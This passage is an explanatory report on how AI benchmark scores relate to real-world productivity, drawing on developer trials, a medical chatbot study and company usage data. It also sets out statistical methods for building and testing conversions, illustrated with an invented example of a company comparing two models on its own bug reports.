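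Wang and colleagues measured how closely benchmarks resemble the labour market, not how well scores predict results in it, so their findings don't prove that scores are poor predictors of legal or managerial work. If skill at programming carried over fully to drafting contracts, the shortage of legal tasks wouldn't matter, and they acknowledge that better software skills could speed up work in many other fields. We need experiments with people to find out how well scores predict results.

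### Developers with and without AI

The best-known experiment is a METR trial from the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

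The models in that trial, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are long outdated. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the results:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
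| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. But both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR thinks the estimates probably understate the speedup, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

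Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time for 40 of them by 60% but makes no difference to the rest. It saves 24% overall. If the developer keeps half of those 40 out of the trial, AI speeds up only 20 of the remaining 80 tasks, and the measured saving drops to 15%.

The measurements had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, so the two conditions weren't fully comparable.

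METR considers the new data only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, but thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, calling the acceleration from recent models material. A larger gain is plausible, since the same ten people took part in both trials and the estimate changed a lot. But neither trial compared one AI model with another, so we can't use them to estimate how much a gap in benchmark scores matters.

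### From success rates to hours saved

A model can have a respectable success rate and still slow people down. In January, METR (2026) explained that converting a time horizon into a speed-up would require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work themselves.

Suppose that a task takes two hours by hand, and that a person who tries AI first spends some time on instructions and checking. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task by hand. With a success probability of p, the expected time in minutes is the overhead plus 120 × (1 − p):

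| Success probability | 20 minutes of overhead | 60 minutes of overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92 min | 132 min |
| 60% | 68 min | 108 min |
| 80% | 44 min | 84 min |

With an hour of overhead, the task takes 10% longer with the 40% system than by hand, and 10% less time with the 60% system. Each ten-point increase in the success rate saves 12 minutes in either column, but a system whose work is quicker to check can help just as much. The calculation also assumes that the person notices every failure.

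The same formula gives the value of a longer time horizon. On a METR curve with a steepness of 0.8, doubling a model's horizon from two hours to four raises its chance of success on a two-hour task from 50% to 63.5%. With 20 minutes of overhead, the person's expected time falls from 80 minutes to 64, making them 1.25 times as fast. METR warns that the real benefit could be smaller, because a model that fails less often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Some work also isn't worth automating below a success rate of about 98%.

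### What one change of model was worth

METR has since run a different kind of trial, which comes much closer to measuring how a gap between two models affects people's results. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had the same job, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) METR randomly assigned each person to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human time.

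People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

This design avoids the worst problems of the developer trials, because participants could not withhold tasks and did not have to work without AI. METR also counted only active human time, so letting an agent run while doing something else did not distort the result.

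The size of the benchmark gap that corresponds to the speed-up is harder to estimate. METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is too wide to establish how many times longer another model's horizon is. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough comparison using Opus 4.8, a later version of Opus 4.6. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the index's projects, while Opus 4.8, which had a smaller budget, succeeded on 8.3%. The gap is 7.5 percentage points, or 0.73 in log-odds.

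Fable 5 therefore completed 1.9 times as many projects as Opus 4.8. That ratio compares projects that an agent finished alone, while the speed-up of 1.8 compares hours of human work on a single task. Nothing suggests that the two figures would be as close for another pair of models. To turn score gaps into speed-ups, METR would have to repeat the trial on more than one task and with several pairs of models, some with similar scores and some with very different ones.

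A speed-up of 1.8 doesn't mean that the final result was 1.8 times as good, either. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours. The Fable 5 group would have reached 20 minutes after 4.4 hours, but if the easy improvements had run out by then, it might have only got down to 18 minutes by the end of the eight hours. The change of model would matter a lot to someone who needed the work finished sooner, but very little to someone who only wanted the fastest script.

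Current models are also best suited to work like speeding up a script, because anyone can check progress by timing the script. Kinniment and colleagues found models weaker on research tasks that require judgement, so a trial using such a task might show a much smaller difference.

### From one task to a whole job

Most researchers spend only part of their time on work like this. In July, METR (2026) modelled how a speed-up in coding affects a researcher's total output:

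U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the overall gain, g is the speed-up in coding, and β is the share of time that went to coding before the speed-up. The elasticity σ describes how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. At σ = 0, extra code can't make up for any of the shortage, because every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. At σ = 1, the formula becomes g^β. METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tries a range.

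If we take 1.8 as the speed-up for all of a researcher's coding, the overall gains are:

| Share of time on coding | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.64 |

The share of time matters far more here than the elasticity, but the elasticity becomes more important with larger speed-ups. If coding became ten times as fast and took up half of the researcher's time, the overall gain would be 1.8 at σ = 0 but 5.5 at σ = 2. Two teams could then get very different benefits from the same model, depending on whether they can use much more code.

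People also take on different tasks when some become faster to do. METR distinguishes between the gains on the tasks people did before, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher used to do 20 analyses in a 40-hour week. With AI, the analyses take 30 hours, and the researcher spends the other ten building ten interactive dashboards, each of which would have taken ten hours by hand and is worth half as much as an analysis.

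| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks | 40 hours | 30 hours | 1.33 |
| Time for the new mix of tasks | 140 hours | 40 hours | 3.5 |
| Value of a week's work, in analyses | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |

Without AI, the researcher would never have made the dashboards, but each one feels like a day saved, so the researcher is most likely to notice the largest figure. In a survey that METR (2026) reported in May, technical workers estimated the change in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR suspects that many people answer such questions by thinking about speed, which usually overstates value. Developers in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, so self-reported estimates need checking against other measures.

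### Patients and chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from the University of Oxford, reports one large trial in which members of the public who asked chatbots about symptoms did far worse than the chatbots did alone. People asking about their symptoms can't test an answer the way programmers usually can, by running the code.

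The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read descriptions of medical situations and decided what might be wrong and what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
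|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. Anyone who took 94.9% as a patient's chance of learning what was wrong would have overestimated it by about 60 percentage points.

In the conversations, participants often left out details that the chatbot needed, and the chatbots sometimes misread what they were told. As a result, a relevant condition came up in only about 65% to 75% of the conversations. In roughly half of those, the participant then failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. A chatbot with more medical knowledge would not have helped much, because lack of knowledge caused only a small part of the failures.

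The researchers also tried standard medical exam questions and had other AI models play the patients. Neither method predicted how badly real people would do.

The participants were not ill themselves, and real patients can describe symptoms that a written scenario leaves out. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The exact figures are out of date, but the method is still useful. A company that wants its customers to use a chatbot can test it alone and with customers, then compare the results.

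### Success rates in everyday use

AI companies can also look at how often their systems succeed on the tasks people actually give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures for its own researchers. They count a task as a success only if an agent completed it without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
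|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task made an even larger difference. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. That gap is 2.4 in log-odds, about seven times the gap between benchmark scores of 80% and 85%. Someone at OpenAI could better predict whether an agent would finish a job by knowing the kind of job than by comparing two leading models.

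OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase since March. For example, if agents went from writing only serving code to spending 39% of their work on monitoring, their overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the model. This is an extreme case, and the success rates behind it, 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, cover tasks of all lengths. But monitoring was among the uses that had grown notably by August, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

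The same report found that researchers were handing over more long and complex tasks, which would tend to lower success rates. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which change had the larger effect.

OpenAI doesn't have a test suite for this work. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 37 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 43 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI also counted successes in which a person had stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, so an agent is much less likely to finish such a task alone than with help.

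Anthropic publishes similar data in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The January 2026 edition covers a sample of conversations from November 2025. Anthropic used Claude to assess from each transcript whether the task had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. Among businesses that reach Claude through their own software, success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to about 45% on tasks of more than five hours. The fitted success rate reached 50% at 3.5 hours for these businesses and at about 19 hours for people who used the Claude app.

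These declines are small compared with those on a METR curve. On a METR curve with a two-hour horizon and a steepness of 0.8, the chance of success falls from 75% on a half-hour task to 25% on an eight-hour one. The business data imply a steepness of about 0.2.

### Why the curves from use are flatter

METR's agents attempt every task in the suite, whereas Claude's users tend to bring only tasks they expect it to complete. This selection matters most for long tasks, because more of them are too hard for Claude.

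In a hypothetical example, a system has a 90% chance of success on easy tasks and a 10% chance on hard ones. Longer tasks are more often hard. A benchmark includes all of them, while users hand over every easy task but only a quarter of the hard ones:

| Task length | Share that are easy | Success on the benchmark | Success in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 74% |
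| 16 hours | 20% | 26% | 50% |

Success falls by 60 points on the benchmark and by 39 points in use between the shortest and longest tasks. A manager who read the last column as the chance of success on any 16-hour task would expect nearly twice as many successes as the system could achieve.

People can also help a system succeed by splitting a long job into steps and correcting a mistake before it ruins the rest. This probably explains part of the difference between the two Anthropic figures, because people in the app can respond to each answer, while businesses often send a single request through their software.

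Measurement errors also flatten the curve, even if users choose tasks at random. If the classifier misjudged one task in five, a true success rate of 75% would appear as 65% and a true rate of 25% as 35%, so a 50-point decline would look like a 30-point one. Wrong estimates of task length have the same effect, as they do in METR's data. Selection by users can't explain why success on short tasks was only 60% in the business data, but classifier mistakes or unclear requests might.

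The steepness of OpenAI's curve, by contrast, is within the range that Zhao found for leading models on METR's tasks. Its two October figures imply a steepness of about 0.66 if we place them at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale. One likely reason the curve isn't flatter is that OpenAI's latest figures exclude successes with human help. The March figures imply a steeper curve, of about 1.0. Better selection by researchers could have flattened the curve since then, but two points per curve are too few to tell.

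How long agents run in practice is an even poorer guide to what they can do. In a passage reposted by the website Ftrain, Anthropic compares METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with turns in its coding tool, Claude Code, where only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the five hours are human working time, and that in real use Claude pauses to ask questions and people interrupt it.

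Selection also makes it hard to see improvement. Suppose a team has 100 tasks a month and delegates those it thinks an agent can complete. It delegates 30 with the old model and 60 with a better one, and 75% succeed in both cases. The agents now complete 45 tasks instead of about 22, but their success rate hasn't changed. If a team becomes more cautious, its success rate can rise while agents do less of the work. Success rates from real use are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks people kept for themselves.

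### Weak predictors or slow ones?

These results may mean that benchmark scores predict outcomes only weakly. Users picked up little of the chatbots' medical knowledge. Developers in early 2025 lost time using models that did well on coding tests. Hong found that even the top two models on Epoch AI's index never met the standard for an employee's work.

Others would say that scores do predict outcomes, but only after people have changed how they work. When a model first becomes available, people tend to use it the way they used the last one. They learn only later which tasks to hand over and how to run several agents at once. For example, a team that finishes 10 projects a month might finish 11 with a better model and its old habits. Six months later, after reorganising its work around agents, it might finish 18 with the same model. An experiment would measure a gain of 10% in the first month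 but 80% after the reorganisation.

Software provides most of the evidence for this view. At OpenAI, more than two-thirds of researchers now run an average of at least four agents at once at their daily peak, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). OpenAI's September report adds that its researchers ask each other for technical help less often, and that one team has stopped holding its help sessions. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading here means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

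But these figures describe how people work, not how much they achieve. OpenAI's researchers run more experiments than before, but they also have much more computing power. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But METR measured that improvement on benchmarks with clearly defined tasks, so using it to show that benchmark gains lead to real-world gains would be circular.

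For software, the second view still seems closer to the truth. The developers who returned for METR's later trial went from losing time with AI to probably saving it, and many of their colleagues no longer wanted to work without it. Better models probably contributed to that change. The fixed-task pilot suggests that some of the benefit comes quickly, since a newer model made a large difference within a single working day, though the participants may have had plenty of practice with earlier models.

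The medical trial is harder to classify. Its participants had no chance to learn from experience, so better habits might have improved their results. But most people rarely ask about a serious illness, and they often don't find out whether the advice was right, while programmers get that feedback many times a day.

The developer trials can't separate the two explanations, because the models and people's habits changed together. METR could separate them with its fixed-task design by giving people one model for six months, then comparing their performance on another task of the same kind with that of a similar group new to the model. Any advantage for the experienced group would come from practice. If practice made no difference, the case for a delayed effect would be much weaker.

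## How can a conversion for a particular use be built and tested?

A company can test two models on some of its own work and grade the results. Grading takes time, so a good forecast made beforehand would be valuable. A benchmark score gives the same forecast for every task, easy or hard. Some researchers have tried to make better forecasts by looking at what each task requires.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

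*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") that rates each task on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Levels run from 0, meaning no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people could solve a task at each further level. A 19th rating records how hard the answer is to guess, because a model can pass a multiple-choice question by luck.

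GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written descriptions of each level. Its ratings agreed well with those that five of the researchers had settled on for a sample of 900 questions.

Fifteen models then answered the questions. For each scale, such as knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate at each level, using only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. They fit a logistic curve, and the model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and averages 62% on the questions used to fit the curve. Adding many more level-5 questions would pull the average below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. Other models' results don't affect a model's ability either, whereas they do in item response theory.

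A model's profile consists of its 18 abilities. A small DeepSeek model has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with typical demand levels of 2 or less on these scales. On the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demand levels of 4 or 5, it scores 13.3%.

For single questions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest for each model, which averages the output of many decision trees to turn the 19 ratings into a probability of success. They evaluate these forecasts by AUROC and calibration error. The AUROC is the chance that a question the model got right has a higher forecast than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The calibration error is the average distance between the forecasts and the observed success rates.

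In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues also try a plain logistic regression, and a random forest that gets only the ratings for unusualness, length and guessability. The table gives the AUROC for each predictor, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets:

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, all 19 ratings | 0.84 (1) | 0.81 (2) | 0.75 (4) |
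| Logistic regression, all 19 ratings | 0.80 (2) | 0.78 (3) | 0.71 (6) |
| Random forest, three ratings | 0.74 (1) | 0.70 (5) | 0.64 (9) |

On familiar tasks, a language model trained on the text of the questions separated successes from failures about as well as the full random forest, but its calibration error was 4 points, compared with 1 for the forest. On new tasks, the language model's AUROC fell to 0.79, and the AUROC of a predictor based on word statistics fell to 0.74. Both AUROCs fell much further on new benchmarks. Forecasting a model's average score for every question gives an AUROC of 0.5 by definition.

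These are good results for forecasts that don't require running the model. But the three ratings in the bottom row have little to do with reasoning or knowledge, and they account for much of the accuracy on familiar tasks. The forecasts are also less accurate for unfamiliar work and strong models, where a buyer most needs them. On new benchmarks, the logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.81 for GPT-4o but only 0.61 for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the range of demands their benchmarks cover and a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. That shortage is worse now, because today's models are far stronger than o1.

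The questions also differ from office work in that they are text only and have objective answers. The researchers dropped about 12% of them because two AI graders could not settle whether an answer was right. A company can still use the ratings to describe its own tasks. It may not need all 19, since the six most informative gave an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks.

### Choosing and grading the tasks

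A company needs outcomes on its own tasks to check whatever forecasts it starts from. The first step is to write down what counts as success before anyone sees a result. The definition has to be more specific than "good quality", for example "The reviewer would send this to the customer after at most five minutes of editing."

The company then draws tasks from its recent work, including those its staff would not think of handing to an AI system. Both models attempt the same tasks in the harness the company will use. People grade the results without knowing which model produced them, and a second person regrades some to measure how often graders disagree.

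A random sample of tasks is the safe choice, but grouping the tasks first can give a more accurate estimate. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of choosing a fifth of a benchmark's tasks to estimate each agent's score on the whole benchmark. They tested these methods on ten agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, estimates from 100 random tasks were off by a median of 3.3 percentage points. Category partition, which sorts tasks into groups by features such as project and length and then takes one from each group in turn, had an error of 1.8 points. For one agent, it cut the cost of the test from $225 to $47, and the estimate was within 0.8 points of the full score.

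Category partition had the lowest error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on a set of programming contest problems its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. The method picks long tasks first and takes as many tasks from small groups as from large ones, which may explain the larger error. *Scales++* (2025) instead selects subsets by task demands, using 16 scales like ADeLe's.

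Choosing hard tasks badly distorts the estimated success rate. When an AI judge picked the 100 tasks on SWE-bench Verified that looked hardest, the agents failed 53 of them, compared with 27 in a random sample. This selection is useful for finding weaknesses, but its estimate of the success rate was off by 26 points. Tasks that about half of other agents solve are good for telling agents apart, but they also gave a poor estimate, off by 12.6 points. Asgari and colleagues measured all these errors against the full benchmark, so even a subset that matched it perfectly would still differ from real work in the ways the benchmark does.

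### An invented example with 100 tasks

Imagine a software company whose support team receives routine and complex bug reports. Routine ones make up 70% of the work. The company samples 50 of each kind, because a plain random sample of 100 would contain only about 30 complex ones. It gives all 100 to model A, which it uses now, and to model B, which costs more. These are the invented results:

| Tasks | Both succeed | Only B | Only A | Neither | A's rate | B's rate |
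|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 routine | 38 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 82% | 88% |
| 50 complex | 15 | 12 | 5 | 18 | 40% | 54% |
| All 100 | 53 | 18 | 8 | 21 | 61% | 71% |

B leads by 10 points in the sample, but the sample has too many complex tasks. Weighting each kind by its real share gives:

A: 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 40% = 69.4%

B: 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 54% = 77.8%

The lead on the real task mix is therefore 8.4 points. Its standard error comes from the tasks on which the two models disagree. With the formula for paired results, the lead has a standard error of 5.9 points on routine tasks and 8.0 points on complex ones. Weighting works on these errors too:

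SE = √(0.7² × 5.9² + 0.3² × 8.0²) ≈ 4.8 points

The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −1.0 to +17.8 points. B is probably better, and if the two models cost the same, the company should choose B. But if B must lead by at least five points to be worth its price, 100 tasks are too few to tell whether it does.

### Fitting a curve

The company has measured A and B directly and needs no conversion to compare them. A conversion becomes useful when model C comes out and nobody has tried it on bug reports yet. One simple version is a logistic regression:

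log-odds of success = a + b × S + c × F

S is the model's benchmark score, converted to log-odds. F is a task feature, here 1 for a complex bug and 0 for a routine one. A program fits a, b and c to the observed successes and failures, as METR does for its curves. A company could use a capability index for S and add further task features, such as estimated length or one of the ADeLe ratings, but with 100 tasks it should add very few.

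Suppose A scored 80% on a public benchmark and B scored 85%, a gap of 0.35 in log-odds. The fitted gap on the company's bugs is 0.54, so b is about 1.5. The coefficient c is −1.9, so the kind of bug changes the log-odds more than three times as much as the choice between A and B.

Model C scores 90% on the benchmark, so the formula gives it a 94% chance of success on a routine bug and 70% on a complex one, or 87% on the real mix. But that forecast depends heavily on b, which two models are barely enough to estimate. The 95% interval for the gap between A and B on these bugs runs from about 0 to 1.1 in log-odds, so C might be no better than B or might succeed 93% of the time. A line also fits any two models exactly, so the fit can't show whether the benchmark predicts anything. The company would learn more by running four or five older models with widely spaced scores on the same 100 tasks.

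### Platt scaling

Sometimes a company already has a forecast for each task. It may come from METR's curve, from a predictor like the ones above or from an AI model asked how likely it is to succeed. Platt scaling corrects such forecasts. John Platt introduced it in 1999 to turn the raw output of a classifier into probabilities. Applied to a forecast q, it gives:

log-odds of corrected forecast = A × (log-odds of q) + B

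As before, a program fits the two numbers A and B to known outcomes. If A is below 1, the correction pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%. B moves all the forecasts up or down.

Ben, the forecaster in the first section, gave 95% to the five tasks that the system finished and 85% to the five that it didn't. A plain fit would increase A without limit, because the best possible correction turns 95% into certain success and 85% into certain failure. Ten tasks are too few to justify that certainty. Platt's version avoids this by fitting to 6/7 for a success and 1/7 for a failure, instead of 1 and 0. That makes A about 3.0 and B about −6.9, and the corrected forecasts are 86% and 14%.

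Ann's forecasts put two tasks in the wrong order, and Platt scaling can't fix that because it keeps tasks in the same order. It can also hide opposite errors. If forecasts are ten points too high for complex bugs and ten points too low for routine ones, fitting a single A and B to all bugs may leave both errors in place. Fitting a separate B for each kind of bug would correct most of both errors.

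### Testing on later tasks

A curve nearly always looks better on the tasks used to fit it than on new ones. The company should therefore write down forecasts for next month's tasks before running them. It can then compare their Brier score with that of a simpler forecast, such as last month's success rate for each kind of bug. If forecasts that use the benchmark score and extra features don't beat the simpler one, the company should drop those inputs.

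In the invented example, model B gets 60 new bugs, 42 routine and 18 complex. The earlier success rates of 88% and 54% predict about 47 successes. Allowing for luck in both the old sample and the new one, anything from 39 to 54 would fit the prediction. If B succeeds on only 35, something has changed. But a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate would probably go unnoticed, so the company should pool results over several months.

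A change of model or harness requires a new fit, as a new version of Stockfish does. The old outcomes still help, because they show which kinds of task tend to be hard. If the company assumes this pattern has stayed the same, it can keep the other coefficients and re-estimate only the overall level, which takes a few dozen tasks instead of hundreds. It should also replace some tasks each time, so that nobody tunes the harness to a fixed set.

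### Combining human and automatic grades

An automatic grader can mark thousands of results, but people may disagree with its verdicts. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human grades to correct a large number of automatic ones:

estimate = automatic pass rate on the large set + average of (human grade − automatic grade) on the small set

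Suppose the grader passes 84% of 2,000 results from one model. People also grade another 100 results, chosen at random from the same work. They accept 71 of these, while the grader passes 83. The grader therefore overstates the success rate by 12 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 84% − 12% = 72%.

The precision depends mostly on how often the automatic and human grades disagree. If they disagree on 16 of the 100 results, the standard error is 3.9 points. The 100 human grades alone would give 4.5 points, so the 2,000 automatic grades improve precision only as much as 35 more human grades would. With five disagreements, the standard error would be 2.4 points, about the same as with 370 human grades alone. A later version of the method gives the automatic grades less weight when they match the human grades poorly.

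To estimate the gap between two models, the company applies the same formula to the difference between their grades on each task, because the automatic grader may overstate one model's pass rate more than the other's. If it overstates A's pass rate by 12 points and B's by only 4, the automatic gap is wrong by 8 points, however many tasks it covers. The results that people grade must also be chosen at random, because the correction will be too large if they check only the results that look suspicious.

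### How many tasks a five-point gap takes

The number depends on how often the two models disagree. For a paired test in which a share D of the tasks goes to only one of the models, and one model truly leads by g, the usual formula is:

n ≈ 7.85 × (D − g²)/g²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero. The results are:

| Tasks that only one model solves | Tasks needed for a 5-point lead | Tasks needed for a 10-point lead |
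|---|---|---|
| 15% | 460 | 110 |
| 20% | 620 | 150 |
| 30% | 930 | 230 |

In the invented example, the models disagree on 26 of the 100 tasks, so reliably detecting a five-point lead would take about 810 tasks. The 100 tasks are enough to reliably detect a lead of about 14 points. Giving each model its own tasks would be less efficient, because telling an 80% success rate from an 85% one would then take about 900 tasks per model, and people would have to grade 1,800 results.

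Milletarì and Kundu showed with a simulated benchmark that repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Many companies don't have 800 suitable tasks or the staff to grade them, but they can still rule out a large difference in either direction, which may be all they need to choose the cheaper model.

### Right about levels, wrong about differences

A well-calibrated conversion can still get the gap between two models wrong. The clearest evidence concerns a different choice, whether an AI agent should search the web again or answer with what it has. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) tested both options several times from the same starting point and recorded how often the agent's answer was right. Another AI model forecast each option's chance of success without seeing the answers.

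The raw forecasts had a Brier score of 0.237 on 1,632 questions, worse than the 0.215 from using the average success rate of each option. A correction fitted to 120 earlier questions improved the score to 0.180. Nearly all of the improvement over the average rates came from better predictions of how hard each question was. Using the average success rate for each type of question achieved 89% of that improvement.

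The corrected forecasts were almost useless for predicting where searching would help. Search raised the success rate by 5.7 points on average, but the gain varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of 21 points. None of the methods that learned from the earlier questions explained even 2% of that variation. Training on up to 1,100 questions, with the same agent and search engine, didn't help much either. Forecasting as if search never made a difference gave a Brier score of 0.181, practically as good as the corrected forecast's.

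The reason is partly arithmetic. For any two options, the expected Brier score, averaged over both, splits into three parts:

(error in the average of the two forecasts)² + ¼ × (error in their difference)² + unavoidable luck

The same formula applies to two models. Suppose model A succeeds 70% of the time and model B 75%, while a conversion predicts 75% for A and 70% for B. The average prediction is right, but the predicted gap is off by 10 percentage points. This error raises the Brier score by only 0.0025, from about 0.199 to 0.201. A company that checked only the Brier score would hardly notice that the conversion had ranked the models in the wrong order. To catch this, the company needs to separately test both models on the same tasks and compare the predicted gap with the observed one.

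Ning and colleagues compared two actions by one agent, and the gap between two models may be easier to predict. Their result also matters less to a company that will use one model for everything, because it needs only the average gap on its task mix. It can estimate that average without knowing which tasks produce the gap.

The problem is more serious for a company that wants to send each task to the model that suits it best. In the search study, one rule decided whether to search after seeing two trial runs of each option on the same question. It did 2.5 points better than always making the same choice, after subtracting the cost of searching but not the cost of the trial runs. A cheaper rule had the agent answer twice and search only if the answers differed. With its own cost included, it did 1.25 points worse than always searching.

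The software company would face the same difficulty if it wanted to pay for model B only on complex bugs. B led by 14 points on complex bugs and 6 points on routine ones, but the 95% interval for the difference between those leads runs from about −12 to +28 points, so B's advantage could be larger on routine bugs.
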